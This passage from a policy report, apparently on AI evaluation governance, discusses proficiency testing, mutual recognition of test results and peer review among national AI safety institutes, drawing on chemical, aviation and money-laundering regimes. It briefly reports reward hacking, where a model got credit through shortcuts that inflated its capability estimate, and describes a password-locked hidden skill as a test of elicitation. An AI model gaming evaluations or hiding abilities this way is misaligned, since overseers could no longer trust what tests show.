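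Institutes could do the same with an AI model. Suppose seven of them test one exact version on the same 200 tasks and get 49%, 50%, 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 63%. The median is 51%. If the organizer tolerates a standard deviation of 3 points, the last institute scores (63 − 51) ÷ 3 = 4 and has to explain its result. The others all score between −1 and 1. The 2024 pilot worked much like this, although the Network did not call it a proficiency test. Singapore's 89.9% stood out, and the search for a reason uncovered a problem that nobody would have noticed from one institute's results.

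The organizer of a water test knows how much lead is in the sample, but nobody knows a model's true ability. The institute with 63% may have made an error, such as leaving the answers where the model could find them, or it may have been the only one to write good prompts. On SQuAD2.0, the American score was the highest because the Americans had tried hardest. A proficiency test that pushed every institute towards the median could therefore lead the best one to do worse work.

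If one institute's result is an outlier, the institutes should exchange transcripts, and the organizer should correct whichever side turns out to be wrong. The organizer can also set a test with a known answer. Researchers can train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, and the organizer could ask the institutes to uncover the skill without telling them the password. That would test elicitation directly, though success with an artificially hidden skill may not carry over to naturally hidden ones.

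Institutes could test an open-weight model in this way without any company's permission. This would also avoid the problem of September 2026, when the US and the UK did not have access to the same new model. Institutes could settle differences between their methods on a public model when they are less busy, which would help them interpret later disagreements about unreleased models.

### Leaked and worn-out tasks

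Sharing tasks increases the risk that they will end up in a developer's training data. The institutes can keep shared tasks secret, but a leak is more likely when ten institutes hold them than when one does. If one institute runs a secret test on the developer's own servers, it may expose the questions for the other nine.

A single body could hold the tasks and run the tests. NIST started such a program in July 2026. It scores models on data that developers cannot see, beginning with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). But a central body would lose the benefit of separate measurements unless other institutes occasionally repeated its work. Alternatively, institutes can keep a large secret pool of tasks and draw new ones for each model. They lose some precision, as the table above shows, but a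 leak then spoils only the tasks already drawn.

Tests also become less useful once good models solve nearly every task. In 2024, the Network's members used GSM8K to practice working together, although they knew it was too easy to separate the best models. Such a test can make institutes look more consistent than they are. If a model solves 99% of the tasks with either a poor prompt or an excellent one, a careless institute and a careful one will report the same score. Agreement is better evidence of consistency on tasks that the model solves about half the time.

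Shared tests are especially likely to become outdated, because models improve every few months and ten governments take longer than one to agree on a replacement. AISI's Zero Energy network was already too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. The institutes could agree on rules for replacing tasks instead of on a permanent list. The Network already recommends version numbers for tests. If the institutes also run the old and new versions on the same model once, they can tell how much of a later change in scores comes from the new tasks.

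### Tests that fit one country

A shared test can also be wrong for some of the countries that use it. In the February 2025 exercise, one prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team was grading the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, but the copyright had expired there at the start of 2016. Reproducing the poem was therefore legal, and the prompt could not test whether the model would help someone break the law.

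Differences in manners can also affect grading. Vij and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat "no" can seem rude. A grader that looks for a clear refusal may count a polite one as a failure to refuse. Ideas of what makes a request harmful can differ even between countries that share a language, as the British and American institutes noted about their own countries in their 2024 tests of Claude.

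This is a good reason not to force one test of harmful answers on everyone, but a weaker objection to sharing tests of dangerous abilities. A model that can break into a given computer system in Singapore can also do it in France. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, argues that local infrastructure, regulation and attackers' behavior affect how dangerous an answer is. But those differences mostly affect what a government should conclude from the result. Countries can share a test of the ability, and each can add its own prompts about local law and custom.

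Whether organizations should share a test depends partly on its purpose. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a NIST draft encourages organizations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That makes sense for a hospital choosing software for its own patients. Governments that all want to know whether the same model can attack a power grid have much less need for separate tests, although if they use identical ones, they will all miss the same problems.

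### Unequal computing budgets

Institutes with more money can run longer tests. In the 2025 exercise, the two hacking benchmarks had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so one model could use up to about 3 billion tokens for each combination of settings. With the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt that AISI tried in 2026, the maximum would be about 60 billion. If the shared rules require the higher limit, some members cannot take part, but if they allow only the lower one, every member may underestimate what the best models can do.

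Seah and colleagues describe a method that largely avoids this choice. They recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used, then calculated the score under lower limits by counting only the successes that fell within each limit. An institute that runs a test with 50 million tokens can therefore also report its score at 2.5 million, and a poorer institute can compare its own result with that figure. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent told it has fewer tokens may work differently. But the members would need to agree only on a minimum number of tokens that all of them can afford, and any institute could test with more.

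Poorer institutes can also save money by repeating each task fewer times. In the 2025 exercise, the uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts at each task and then leveled off, so ten attempts cost twice as much as five and reduced the uncertainty little further. In advice that AISI summarized in July 2026, France's institute recommends first asking what decision the result will inform, and starting with a light test to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. The Network's members have not settled whether cheaper versions of a full test count as good practice. They could find out by running both versions on the same model and checking how often the cheaper one misses something.

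## Mutual recognition of results

An institute that lacks the resources for a full test can use the results of one that has already run it. Under mutual recognition, institutes formally agree to accept specified results or decisions from each other without repeating the work. Governments already have such arrangements for chemicals, computer security, medicines and aircraft.

### What one institute can accept from another

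If Institute B wants to use Institute A's work, it could accept as little as A's raw data or as much as A's final decision. Each successive row of the table requires B to trust A more.

| What B accepts | What B still does itself | What B has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test data, such as transcripts | Scores the answers, interprets the score, reaches a verdict | That A ran the test as described |
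| A test report | Interprets the score, reaches a verdict | A's scoring as well |
| A's competence as a tester | Reaches a verdict, without checking the methods behind each report | That A will work equally well next time |
| A's final decision | Nothing, in ordinary cases | A's threshold and its judgment of the risk |

Belgium's use of other states' weapons tests belongs in the upper half of this table. The ICRC rejects relying on other states' legal reviews, and that practice belongs in the last row.

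Two governments can recognise each other's test results while keeping different rules about what to do with them. Adopting identical rules does not guarantee recognition, because each government may still insist on running its own tests.

It also differs from one-sided reliance, in which B uses A's work without any agreement that A will do the same. For example, GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026) reports that since October 2025, European medicine regulators may choose to rely on inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out in third countries. A small institute that acts on one of AISI's published reports does much the same. If AISI later finds a mistake in the report, it has no duty to warn the institute, but a recognition agreement could create that duty.

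### Chemical safety data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has run a mutual recognition scheme for chemical test data since 1981. The background note to the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) gives the scheme's principle as "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere".

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries has a laboratory test it. The laboratory follows the relevant OECD test guidelines, of which there are more than 160, and Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for planning, recording and archiving studies. These rules make one named person responsible for each study and require quality checks by people who take no part in it. If the laboratory has followed both the guidelines and the rules, every other participating government must accept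 the data.

The duty ends there, and each government decides which data it requires and how to interpret them, so one country can ban a pesticide that another approves after both read the same study.

Governments also check each other's supervision of laboratories. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* explains that inspectors from other countries visit each national monitoring program every ten years. Inspectors visited the Swiss GLP Compliance Monitoring Authorities, for instance, in November 2024. According to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, governments need not accept data from a country that has not passed this inspection. A company can tell the OECD if a government rejects a study that it should have accepted.

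A 2019 OECD analysis estimated that the organisation's chemical safety work saves about €318 million a year and costs about €8 million. Almost two-thirds of the savings came from not repeating pesticide tests. Testing one new active ingredient costs a company about €21.5 million, and the OECD estimated that without the scheme a second country would refuse 35% of the data. If repeating that 35% would cost a proportionate share of the total, the company saves about €7.5 million on the second country alone. The 35% comes from surveys of the industries that benefit, so it may be too high, but the savings would exceed the costs even if the true figure were several times lower.

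### Security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for examining the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory evaluates the product, a national body issues a certificate, and the other participants in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognize it. Recognizing a certificate goes further than accepting test data, because the certificate is a finding that the product meets a stated standard. Buyers still decide whether that standard is high enough for them.

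In 2014, the participants narrowed the range of certificates they recognized. Certificates have levels from 1 to 7, and a higher level means a deeper examination. The arrangement of May 2000 covered certificates up to level 4, but its replacement generally stops at level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The main exception is for certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that the participants have agreed on for one type of product.

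Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) explains the change. All participating nations expected the profiles to help make evaluations "repeatable, comparable, effective", although two objected to the level 2 limit. A deep examination leaves more to the evaluator's judgment, so two laboratories could award the same level after rather different work. The participants chose to recognize deep examinations only where they had first agreed on the details.

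Countries kept joining after the narrowing. When Jordan and Belgium joined in December 2024, the arrangement had 33 participants, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Both joined as "certificate consuming" members, which accept other countries' certificates without issuing recognized ones of their own. A government without an AI testing institute could join an AI agreement in the same way.

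The arrangement also has an exception for national security. An older text on the Common Criteria portal lets a participant refuse to recognize a certificate if it is considering the product for protecting classified information, but "in respect of that application only". A European agreement on security certificates from SOG-IS (1999), a group of government agencies, has almost the same exception. A defense ministry can therefore run its own tests on a firewall for its secret networks, while a hospital in the same country relies on the foreign certificate.

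### Inspections of medicine makers

The EU and the US first agreed on mutual recognition in 1998, but the part about inspecting medicine factories took effect only on 1 November 2017. The European Medicines Agency's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) presents the later agreement as an update of the earlier one. In the three years before the inspection part took effect, each side studied how the other inspected factories.

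European countries already audited each other's inspectorates, and from 2014 the FDA sent observers, according to RAPS (2017), an association of regulatory professionals. The observers first watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate, then attended 13 more audits. This let the FDA judge both the inspectorates being audited and the Europeans' willingness to criticize each other.

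Recognition then came country by country. The EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA could inspect to an equivalent standard. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists France, Italy and Spain among the first countries the FDA confirmed in return. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* reports that the agency has now confirmed all 27 members for human medicines and 18 national authorities for veterinary medicines, which the two sides added to the agreement in 2023.

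The FDA sets a date for each partner from which it will use that partner's inspection reports. It considers the partner's latest outside assessment, its conflict-of-interest rules, and whether the partner has corrected faults found in earlier assessments. After that date, the FDA can use an Italian report on an Italian factory instead of sending its own inspectors. Both sides can still carry out their own inspections in certain cases, according to *MRA: EU-US Agreement to recognise GMP Inspections for Veterinary Medicines*.

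This scheme belongs in the third row of the table because each side judges the other's inspectorate once and then trusts its reports. It covers only how a factory makes a medicine, so each side still decides for itself whether the medicine works and is safe enough to sell.

### Aircraft approvals and the 737 MAX

Mutual recognition goes furthest in aviation. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the certificate for Europe. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes a joint plan to accept more of each other's approvals "without any further technical review". On the simplest route, an approval by one authority counts as an approval by the other.

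Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program meant to make the aircraft easier to handle took its data from a single sensor (Engineering News, 2021). When the sensor failed, the program repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Europe had accepted it.

EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the 2011 agreement had led to less and less European involvement in projects that the FAA approved. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA ran its own flight and simulator tests before it cleared the aircraft, and that Ky promised a more independent role for EASA. EASA says the work with Boeing and the FAA took more than 20 months.

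The second review changed less than one might expect, since EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA and cleared the aircraft about ten weeks later. EASA also won further improvements for later years, including a better check on sensor readings, which FlightGlobal reports Boeing must build into the larger 737-10. Broderick wondered in *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* whether regulators were starting to share leadership or taking "potentially disruptive positions of independence".

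The agreement stayed in force. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, says the legal framework is highly harmonized but that its application depends on recent events and appetite for risk. EASA could trust the other authority less without renegotiating the agreement, and could restore that trust later. Aviacionaldia, an aviation news site, has since reported that relations between the two authorities have improved substantially.

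### Four conditions, and where AI stands

Each of these schemes has a common method, a check on its members, a defined scope and a way to opt out. The 737 MAX case suggests that the check matters most over time. EASA and the FAA had a common method and a detailed agreement, but EASA had been reviewing less and less of the FAA's work.

National AI institutes have only part of what they would need for mutual recognition. Their common method, the Network's guidance, does not yet cover agents, so an agreement on cyber results would have to set out its own method. No institute yet undergoes anything like the OECD's peer-review visits. Scope and exit terms are easier to settle, since institutes can write both into a short agreement.

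Test results can also go out of date faster for AI models than for chemicals. A pesticide tested in 1995 is the same substance today, so the data stay valid unless the science changes. Developers may alter an AI model several times a year, and a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

Methods for testing AI systems would also have to change faster than those for chemicals. The OECD has amended its chemical testing guidelines almost every year, and in 2018 its governing council let a technical committee make the amendments itself. AI institutes would need to delegate amendments in a similar way from the start.

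### Who has proposed recognition for AI

The most direct proposal, from *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), is that AISI and the EU's AI Office "mutually recognise evaluation results". It is a single entry in a long table of ideas and has no procedure, but other entries describe parts of one. The two institutes would agree on who evaluates which systems and align their methods of measuring risk. Each would set its own thresholds and separately run the tests that involve sensitive information. Thurnherr and colleagues also thought AISI's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office, which had not yet tested any models.

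*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies would prefer some harmonization between institutes. It also suggests that institutes could specialize, with one studying models' internal workings and another biological risks. Specialization only saves work if the other institutes accept the specialist's findings, so this proposal depends on mutual recognition, although that is not its subject.

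OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (2026) calls for a network of national institutes that would "recognize trusted evidence". The company also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI's proposal for American law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), asks for audits that work across jurisdictions and for private assessors certified by CAISI. Under this proposal, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

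OpenAI's support for mutual recognition is unsurprising, because the company would save time and money if fewer governments repeated each other's tests. That doesn't make the idea bad, since chemical companies had the same interest in the OECD's scheme. But a network whose members recognize each other's evidence is only useful if some of them can act on what they learn.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds a more basic problem. Existing efforts, including the EU's Code of Practice, American state laws and CAISI's work, do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Recognition of test reports can work with different thresholds, but it requires shared definitions, because B cannot use A's finding about "severe risk" without knowing what A means by it.

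Anthropic supports a global system of evaluation that includes tests by governments with the technical capacity to run them. It wrote its policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) mainly for the US and encourages other countries to adapt it. Neither position is a proposal for mutual recognition of test results.

The index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on "mutual recognition of certification". The first criterion for this score is whether a country's accreditation body has joined one of two international arrangements. These arrangements cover laboratories and certifiers of all kinds, so a country can meet the criterion without having accepted a foreign test of an AI model.

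### A worked agreement on cyber tests

Under a modest agreement, one institute could test a new model's hacking ability and send a report to a second institute. The second would accept the report, repeat some of the tests in its own language, and apply its own threshold.

| Term | What A and B agree |
|---|---|
| Model version | One exact checkpoint, which the developer identifies to both |
| Access level | A version without safeguards, with a command line and no internet access |
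| Elicitation effort | Five attempts at each task, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with prompts tuned on other tasks |
| Checks on validity | A reads a sample of transcripts for cheating, refusals and broken tasks |
| Expiry | When the model's weights change, and in any case after six months |
| Corrections | A tells B about any error it finds later |
| Way out | B may reject a report if it gives reasons, or leave the agreement at three months' notice |

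Suppose A runs 200 tasks in English, and the model succeeds on 66% of attempts. A's threshold is 75%, so it takes no action. B's threshold is 55% because many of its hospitals run old software that they cannot quickly repair. B accepts A's figure and warns the hospitals, so the agreement has worked as intended even though the verdicts differ.

B then repeats 50 randomly chosen tasks from the set in its own language, with one attempt at each. The model solves 27 of them, compared with 33 on the first attempts in A's test. It solved eight of the tasks only in A's test and two only in B's. If neither the language nor the tester made any difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in nine, so B has no strong reason to doubt the report.

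If the model had solved only 22 tasks in B's test, with 12 solved only in A's run and one only in B's, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 300 cases. But B has changed both the language and the tester, so it can't tell which of them caused the gap. It should also run the same 50 tasks in English. If its English result matches A's, the cause is the language or a bad translation. If it doesn't, the institutes have to compare their procedures.

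B's two runs take 100 attempts in total, compared with 1,000 for A. B gets a usable result and a check on it with about a tenth of the computation.

The translation is useful even in a test of hacking, because attackers often give instructions in their own language and a model may understand some languages less well. Safeguards may also work less well in some languages, but A's report covers a version without them, so B has to test separately whether the public version refuses harmful requests in B's language.

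### What the terms prevent

The term on elicitation keeps B from treating a low score as proof that a model is safe. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI cyber test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound when performance is still rising. Under the agreement, A should report whether the model was still improving at 50 million tokens. If it was, B can conclude that the model is at least as capable as the score suggests, but not that it falls below a higher threshold.

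Scores can also be too high. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If B had accepted the first figure without asking whether anyone had read the transcripts, it would have relied on an estimate about twice as high as the corrected one.

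The hardest term to write is the one that sets when a report expires. OpenAI's proposal for American law calls for clear thresholds to determine when a new version needs another evaluation, but doesn't suggest any. A rule that reports expire whenever the weights change is simple and covers every retrained model, but it would also cancel reports after trivial changes. If only a classifier changes, the weights stay the same, so A's report on the model's underlying ability would remain valid, but any report on its safeguards would lapse.

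The six-month limit is there because an unchanged model can become more dangerous. Someone may write better software for running it as an agent, and by June it may be able to do tasks that it failed in January.

Favorable and unfavorable results should probably expire under different rules. If country A finds that a model falls below country B's threshold, B should stop relying on that result as soon as the developer retrains the model. If A finds that the model exceeds the threshold, B should keep treating its successors as dangerous until a new test shows that they aren't. Otherwise, a developer could invalidate an unfavorable result by releasing a minor update.

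### Would developers choose the laxest tester?

If every institute accepts every other institute's report, a developer has a reason to go to the one that tests least thoroughly. Keeping separate thresholds removes part of the problem. A developer gains nothing abroad by choosing an institute with a very tolerant threshold, because the other institutes ignore its verdict and apply their own thresholds to the score.

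A developer benefits more from an institute that tests poorly than from one with lenient standards. If an institute spends only two days on a model and writes poor prompts, the model gets a low capability score, which every country in the recognition agreement then accepts. Requiring a minimum level of effort would help, as would repeating a random part of the test. The institutes should also decide who tests which model, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggested, so that the developer can't choose, although this is difficult while testing is voluntary.

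Institutes can also give more weight to high scores. A careless tester is more likely to miss an ability than to find one the model lacks, provided that someone checks for reward hacking. If one institute gets 40% and another gets 66% on the same tasks, a third should normally use 66%. A developer then gains nothing by having a lenient tester review the model as well as a strict one, though it still gains if only the lenient one does.

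Thurnherr and colleagues, by contrast, argue that fragmented rules encourage companies to exploit the differences between countries. Both risks are real. A company can choose where to release a model when each country has its own rules. If countries recognize each other's results carelessly, the company can choose who tests the model on behalf of all of them.

### Errors that spread

When authorities accept one another's results, one authority's mistake can spread to the others, as happened with the 737 MAX. Suppose two competent institutes, A and B, each miss a dangerous ability in 10% of the models that have one. If they test separately and their mistakes are independent, both miss it in only 1% of cases. If B accepts A's report without testing, both miss it in 10%. If B repeats part of the test and catches half of A's misses, both miss it in 5%.

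The benefit of a second full test is smaller than this suggests, because the institutes' mistakes aren't independent. They use much of the same software, read the same guidance, and may both overlook the same kind of attack. If B also misses half of the models that A misses, two full tests fail in 5% of cases, no better than one full test followed by a partial check that catches half of what the first test misses. B would do better to spend its remaining time on something A didn't test.

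Recognition can even help to correct errors, if the agreement requires institutes to announce them. An institute working alone may fix a bug in its grading software without telling anyone, but under such an agreement it has to tell every institute that relied on the affected reports.

### Deference on national security

Governments are reluctant to let other countries decide what threatens them. According to an article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, governments do not want to depend on classified US assessments. In the same article, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, says he doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

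The security certificates show that governments can recognize each other's work without giving up control over their secrets. Their exception for classified uses works because most firewalls don't protect classified information. But most of what AI institutes test for is a matter of national security, so an exception for all of national security would leave hardly anything to recognize.

An AI agreement therefore needs to exempt particular uses, as the certificates do, rather than particular subjects. B could refuse to rely on A's report when deciding whether its intelligence services may use a model, but accept the same report when advising hospitals. The agreement would still exclude classified tests. It would also exclude secret verdicts, such as the NSA's decision that a model is covered, because B cannot examine the evidence for them.

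B would also have to insist on access to the model. During the dispute over AISI's access in September 2026, a recognition agreement would have given the British government American test results to use, provided that CAISI sent its reports. But it would also have given the White House a new argument for keeping models from AISI, that Britain could read the American results instead. B can avoid this by accepting each report only if it receives the same version of the model in time to repeat part of the test.

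## Peer review of one institute by others

Repeating part of a test shows whether one report is sound. A government that relies on many reports from the same institute also needs to know whether that institute usually works carefully. It can learn this from peer review, in which experts from several other institutes examine the institute's methods and finished work against standards they all accept.

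Peer review differs from an audit by a superior body, such as a national audit office, because the auditor has authority over the institute and the institute never reviews the auditor in turn. It also differs from joint testing, in which both institutes measure a model, because peer reviewers examine the people who do the measuring and may never use the model. A favorable peer review doesn't oblige anyone to accept the institute's results, although recognition schemes often require one first.

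Peer reviewers examine the institute rather than the model, so they can work even when test results are secret. For example, they can report that an institute's automated grader makes too many mistakes without revealing how any model scored.

### Mutual evaluation of money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created by the G7 countries, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its members evaluate each other. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) adopted for the current round, a country submits its laws, then evidence that they work. Five or six assessors, mostly from other members, study this material for months and visit the country for about 13 to 16 working days. The assessors include legal, financial and law enforcement experts, and they can meet banks without a government official in the room.

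The members discuss the report at least 27 more weeks later. The country comments on two drafts, and reviewers from countries that did not supply the assessors check whether the ratings fit the evidence and earlier reports. At the final meeting, members can change the team's text only by consensus, so a few friendly governments cannot soften it on their own.

The report separately rates whether a country has the right laws and institutions (technical compliance) and whether they work (effectiveness). FATF publishes the report but keeps the working papers confidential. It gives countries three years to fix the problems. FATF last amended these procedures in June 2026. It can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", or on a "black list" if the country does not cooperate.

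### Better laws, and doubts about what they achieve

The evaluations have coincided with a large change in countries' laws. According to FATF's own figures, reported by the legal news site JD Supra, 76% of countries had satisfactory technical compliance in its 2022 stocktaking, up from 36% in 2012. Practice lagged far behind. According to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*, 52% of countries had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9% met the standard for effectiveness.

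Some of the legal change seems to come from the lists. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse attributes this to banks moving money away from listed countries, which made it costly to do nothing. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, challenged this explanation after rerunning models that had seemed to support it.

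The financial pressure from grey-listing now looks real, though its size is uncertain. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that only 40% to 70% of the loss is reversed after the country leaves the list. They add that this does not show that money laundering fell. They also cite research finding that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

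The evaluations also affect ordinary business. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used differences in when countries were evaluated to estimate the effects of stronger controls. Trade between countries fell by 4% on average, but by much less where a country's policies became more like its trading partners'. Foreign direct investment rose by 8%. The new rules therefore changed how companies trade and invest, but that does not mean governments caught more criminals.

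An AI institute could adopt an excellent testing manual and ignore it whenever a launch is close. Peer reviewers should therefore rate the manual and the practice separately, as FATF does.

### Review missions to nuclear regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's nuclear regulator against the agency's safety standards. The country must request the mission. Under IAEA guidance, it begins by assessing itself, agrees on the scope, and invites a follow-up within four years. EU members, however, must complete a peer review every ten years, according to NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*.

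These missions usefully let states keep some sensitive subjects out of a review. A full review covers ten core modules, and covering the overlap between safety and security is optional. A state may also ask to leave out particular agencies or facilities. The IAEA expects the state to justify the request, and then carries out a "limited-scope" review.

The UK hosted an IAEA mission in 2019 and a follow-up in January 2024. The UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety* (2024) reports that by the follow-up, the UK had dealt with 19 of the 24 recommendations to the reviewers' satisfaction. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* adds that recruitment was still a problem. This is a good record for a process with no grey list, although a closed recommendation shows that the regulator acted, not how much safer anyone became.

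The American results are harder to interpret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hosted 20 experts for two weeks in 2010. They made two recommendations and 20 suggestions, and praised 25 good practices. The NRC may have been a very good regulator, or the experts may have been reluctant to criticize their host.

### How accreditation bodies check each other

Accreditation bodies assess whether testing laboratories are competent, and they also assess each other. *Peer Evaluators*, from IAAC, the accreditation group for the Americas, describes how evaluators read a body's documents, watch its staff assess a laboratory, and examine how it reached its decisions. Evaluators have to be in the room to tell whether assessors ask the hard questions a manual may require.

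The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the recognition arrangement for laboratories until January 2026, when a single organization replaced both ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Accreditation bodies can join only after a peer evaluation, and IAF and ILAC's *IAF-ILAC Multi-Lateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2018) has procedures for suspending or removing them later. IAF (2025) announced a revision that lets evaluators put more effort where a failure would do more harm.

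*Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), by NATA, an Australian accreditation body, explains that these checks allow results from one country to be accepted in others. This is evidence that governments and customers trust the system, but not that it leads laboratories to make fewer mistakes.

### A design for AI institutes

The Network could organize reviews of its ten members. A team might have five people from at least four institutes: a specialist in cyber testing, a specialist in biological testing, a statistician, a software engineer, and a manager who has run tests under a launch deadline.

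Eight weeks before the visit, the institute under review would submit a self-assessment describing how it gets access to models, tests them, and grades and reports the results, and where it thinks it falls short. It would also list every review it completed in the past two years, including unpublished ones, so that it couldn't show only its best work. Meanwhile, the review team would ask developers and other institutes about their experience with the institute, much as FATF asks its members how well the country under evaluation has cooperated with them (FATF, 2024).

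Next, the team chooses a sample of reviews. From a list of 20, it might take three at random, one whose score fell close to the threshold, and one that the developer disputed. The team follows each review from the access agreement to the final report, checking which version the institute tested, how many prompts it tried and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. The team also compares drafts of the report with the final text. At CAISI, this comparison would test the fear that political appointees soften findings.

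The team then grades stored test logs again without seeing the original grades. Suppose a cyber test had 200 attempts, and the institute counted 110 (55%) as successes. The team disagrees about 16 attempts, counting 14 of the institute's failures as successes and two of its successes as failures. If mistakes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 240 cases, so the institute's grading is probably biased. If the institute rechecks the 16 attempts and accepts the team's grades, the score becomes 122 out of 200, or 61%. With a threshold of 60%, the institute should have treated the model as requiring action.

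Re-scoring doesn't require access to the model, so it would have been possible even during the dispute of September 2026. The developer would still have to let foreign reviewers see the logs, and institutes should write this permission into their access agreements. Nobody can read the log of an attempt that runs to 50 million tokens, so the team would need an AI model to find the important passages for people to check. This should be a different model from the institute's own grader, because the same model might repeat the grader's mistakes.

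Re-scoring cannot correct for poor elicitation, because a log records only what the model did with the prompts it received. Reviewers can find some of these failures in the institute's records of its elicitation work, and others through a proficiency test on an open-weight model.

The visit could last five days. The team interviews testers without their managers present, and developers without the institute's staff present. If the institute is testing a model that week, one reviewer can watch.

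The team's report has a public part and a confidential part. The public part gives two ratings each for grading, elicitation, record-keeping and independence, one for the written rules and one for the practice in the sample. The confidential part identifies the models and describes the errors. The reviewed institute can correct factual errors and remove secrets from the public part, but it cannot change the ratings. Someone from an uninvolved institute compares the draft with earlier reports so that ratings such as "adequate" mean the same thing for every institute.

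Two or three reviewers return after two years, sooner than FATF or the IAEA would require, because AI tests change quickly. They re-score a new sample to check whether grading has improved, since an institute could otherwise respond to a finding of bad grading by just rewriting its manual.

### What reviewers need to see

Most secrets can stay where they are, because the team needs full details only for the reviews in its sample.

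| Material | Who sees it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, staffing and review dates | The public | To show how the institute works |
| Tasks, logs and grading rules for sampled reviews | Cleared reviewers, on the institute's computers | To re-score attempts and judge the tasks |
| Thresholds, and when the institute set them | Cleared reviewers | To check that verdicts followed from the results |
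| Model weights, intelligence sources and logs from other reviews | Nobody on the team | None |

Classified tests are harder to peer review. Allied reviewers with clearance could check that the NSA set its cyber threshold before it saw a model's score and applied it equally to every company. They could publish their conclusion without revealing the threshold. If the NSA refused them, a cleared expert from another American agency could re-score the logs under the team's instructions. This expert would be less independent, so the team should disclose the arrangement and, following the IAEA's practice, ask the NSA to justify it.

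### The load on a small institute

FATF's visits alone take 65 to 96 person-days of assessors' time, and the American nuclear review took about 200. An AI institute is much smaller than a country's financial system or nuclear industry, so reviewing one should take less time. These are rough estimates, in person-days, for the design above.

| Work | Institute under review | Review team |
|---|---|---|
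| Self-assessment, finding logs, preparation | 65 | 15 |
| Re-scoring | 0 | 13 |
| Five-day visit | 30 | 25 |
| Report and response | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 110 | 65 |

If each of the ten members hosts a review every four years, the Network needs two or three reviews a year, and each member supplies about 16 person-days of reviewers' time a year. For an institute with ten technical staff, who together work about 2,200 days a year, peer review takes about 6% of capacity in the year the institute is reviewed and under 1% in other years.

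The workload seems manageable, but it would fall on the few people who also test new models. The institute should be able to postpone a visit at short notice when a developer offers early access to a model. Preparation is the largest part of the work, and nuclear regulators have also found it burdensome. An IAEA account of a meeting about its missions records a wish to make self-assessments less demanding without making them less useful.

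### Objections to peer review

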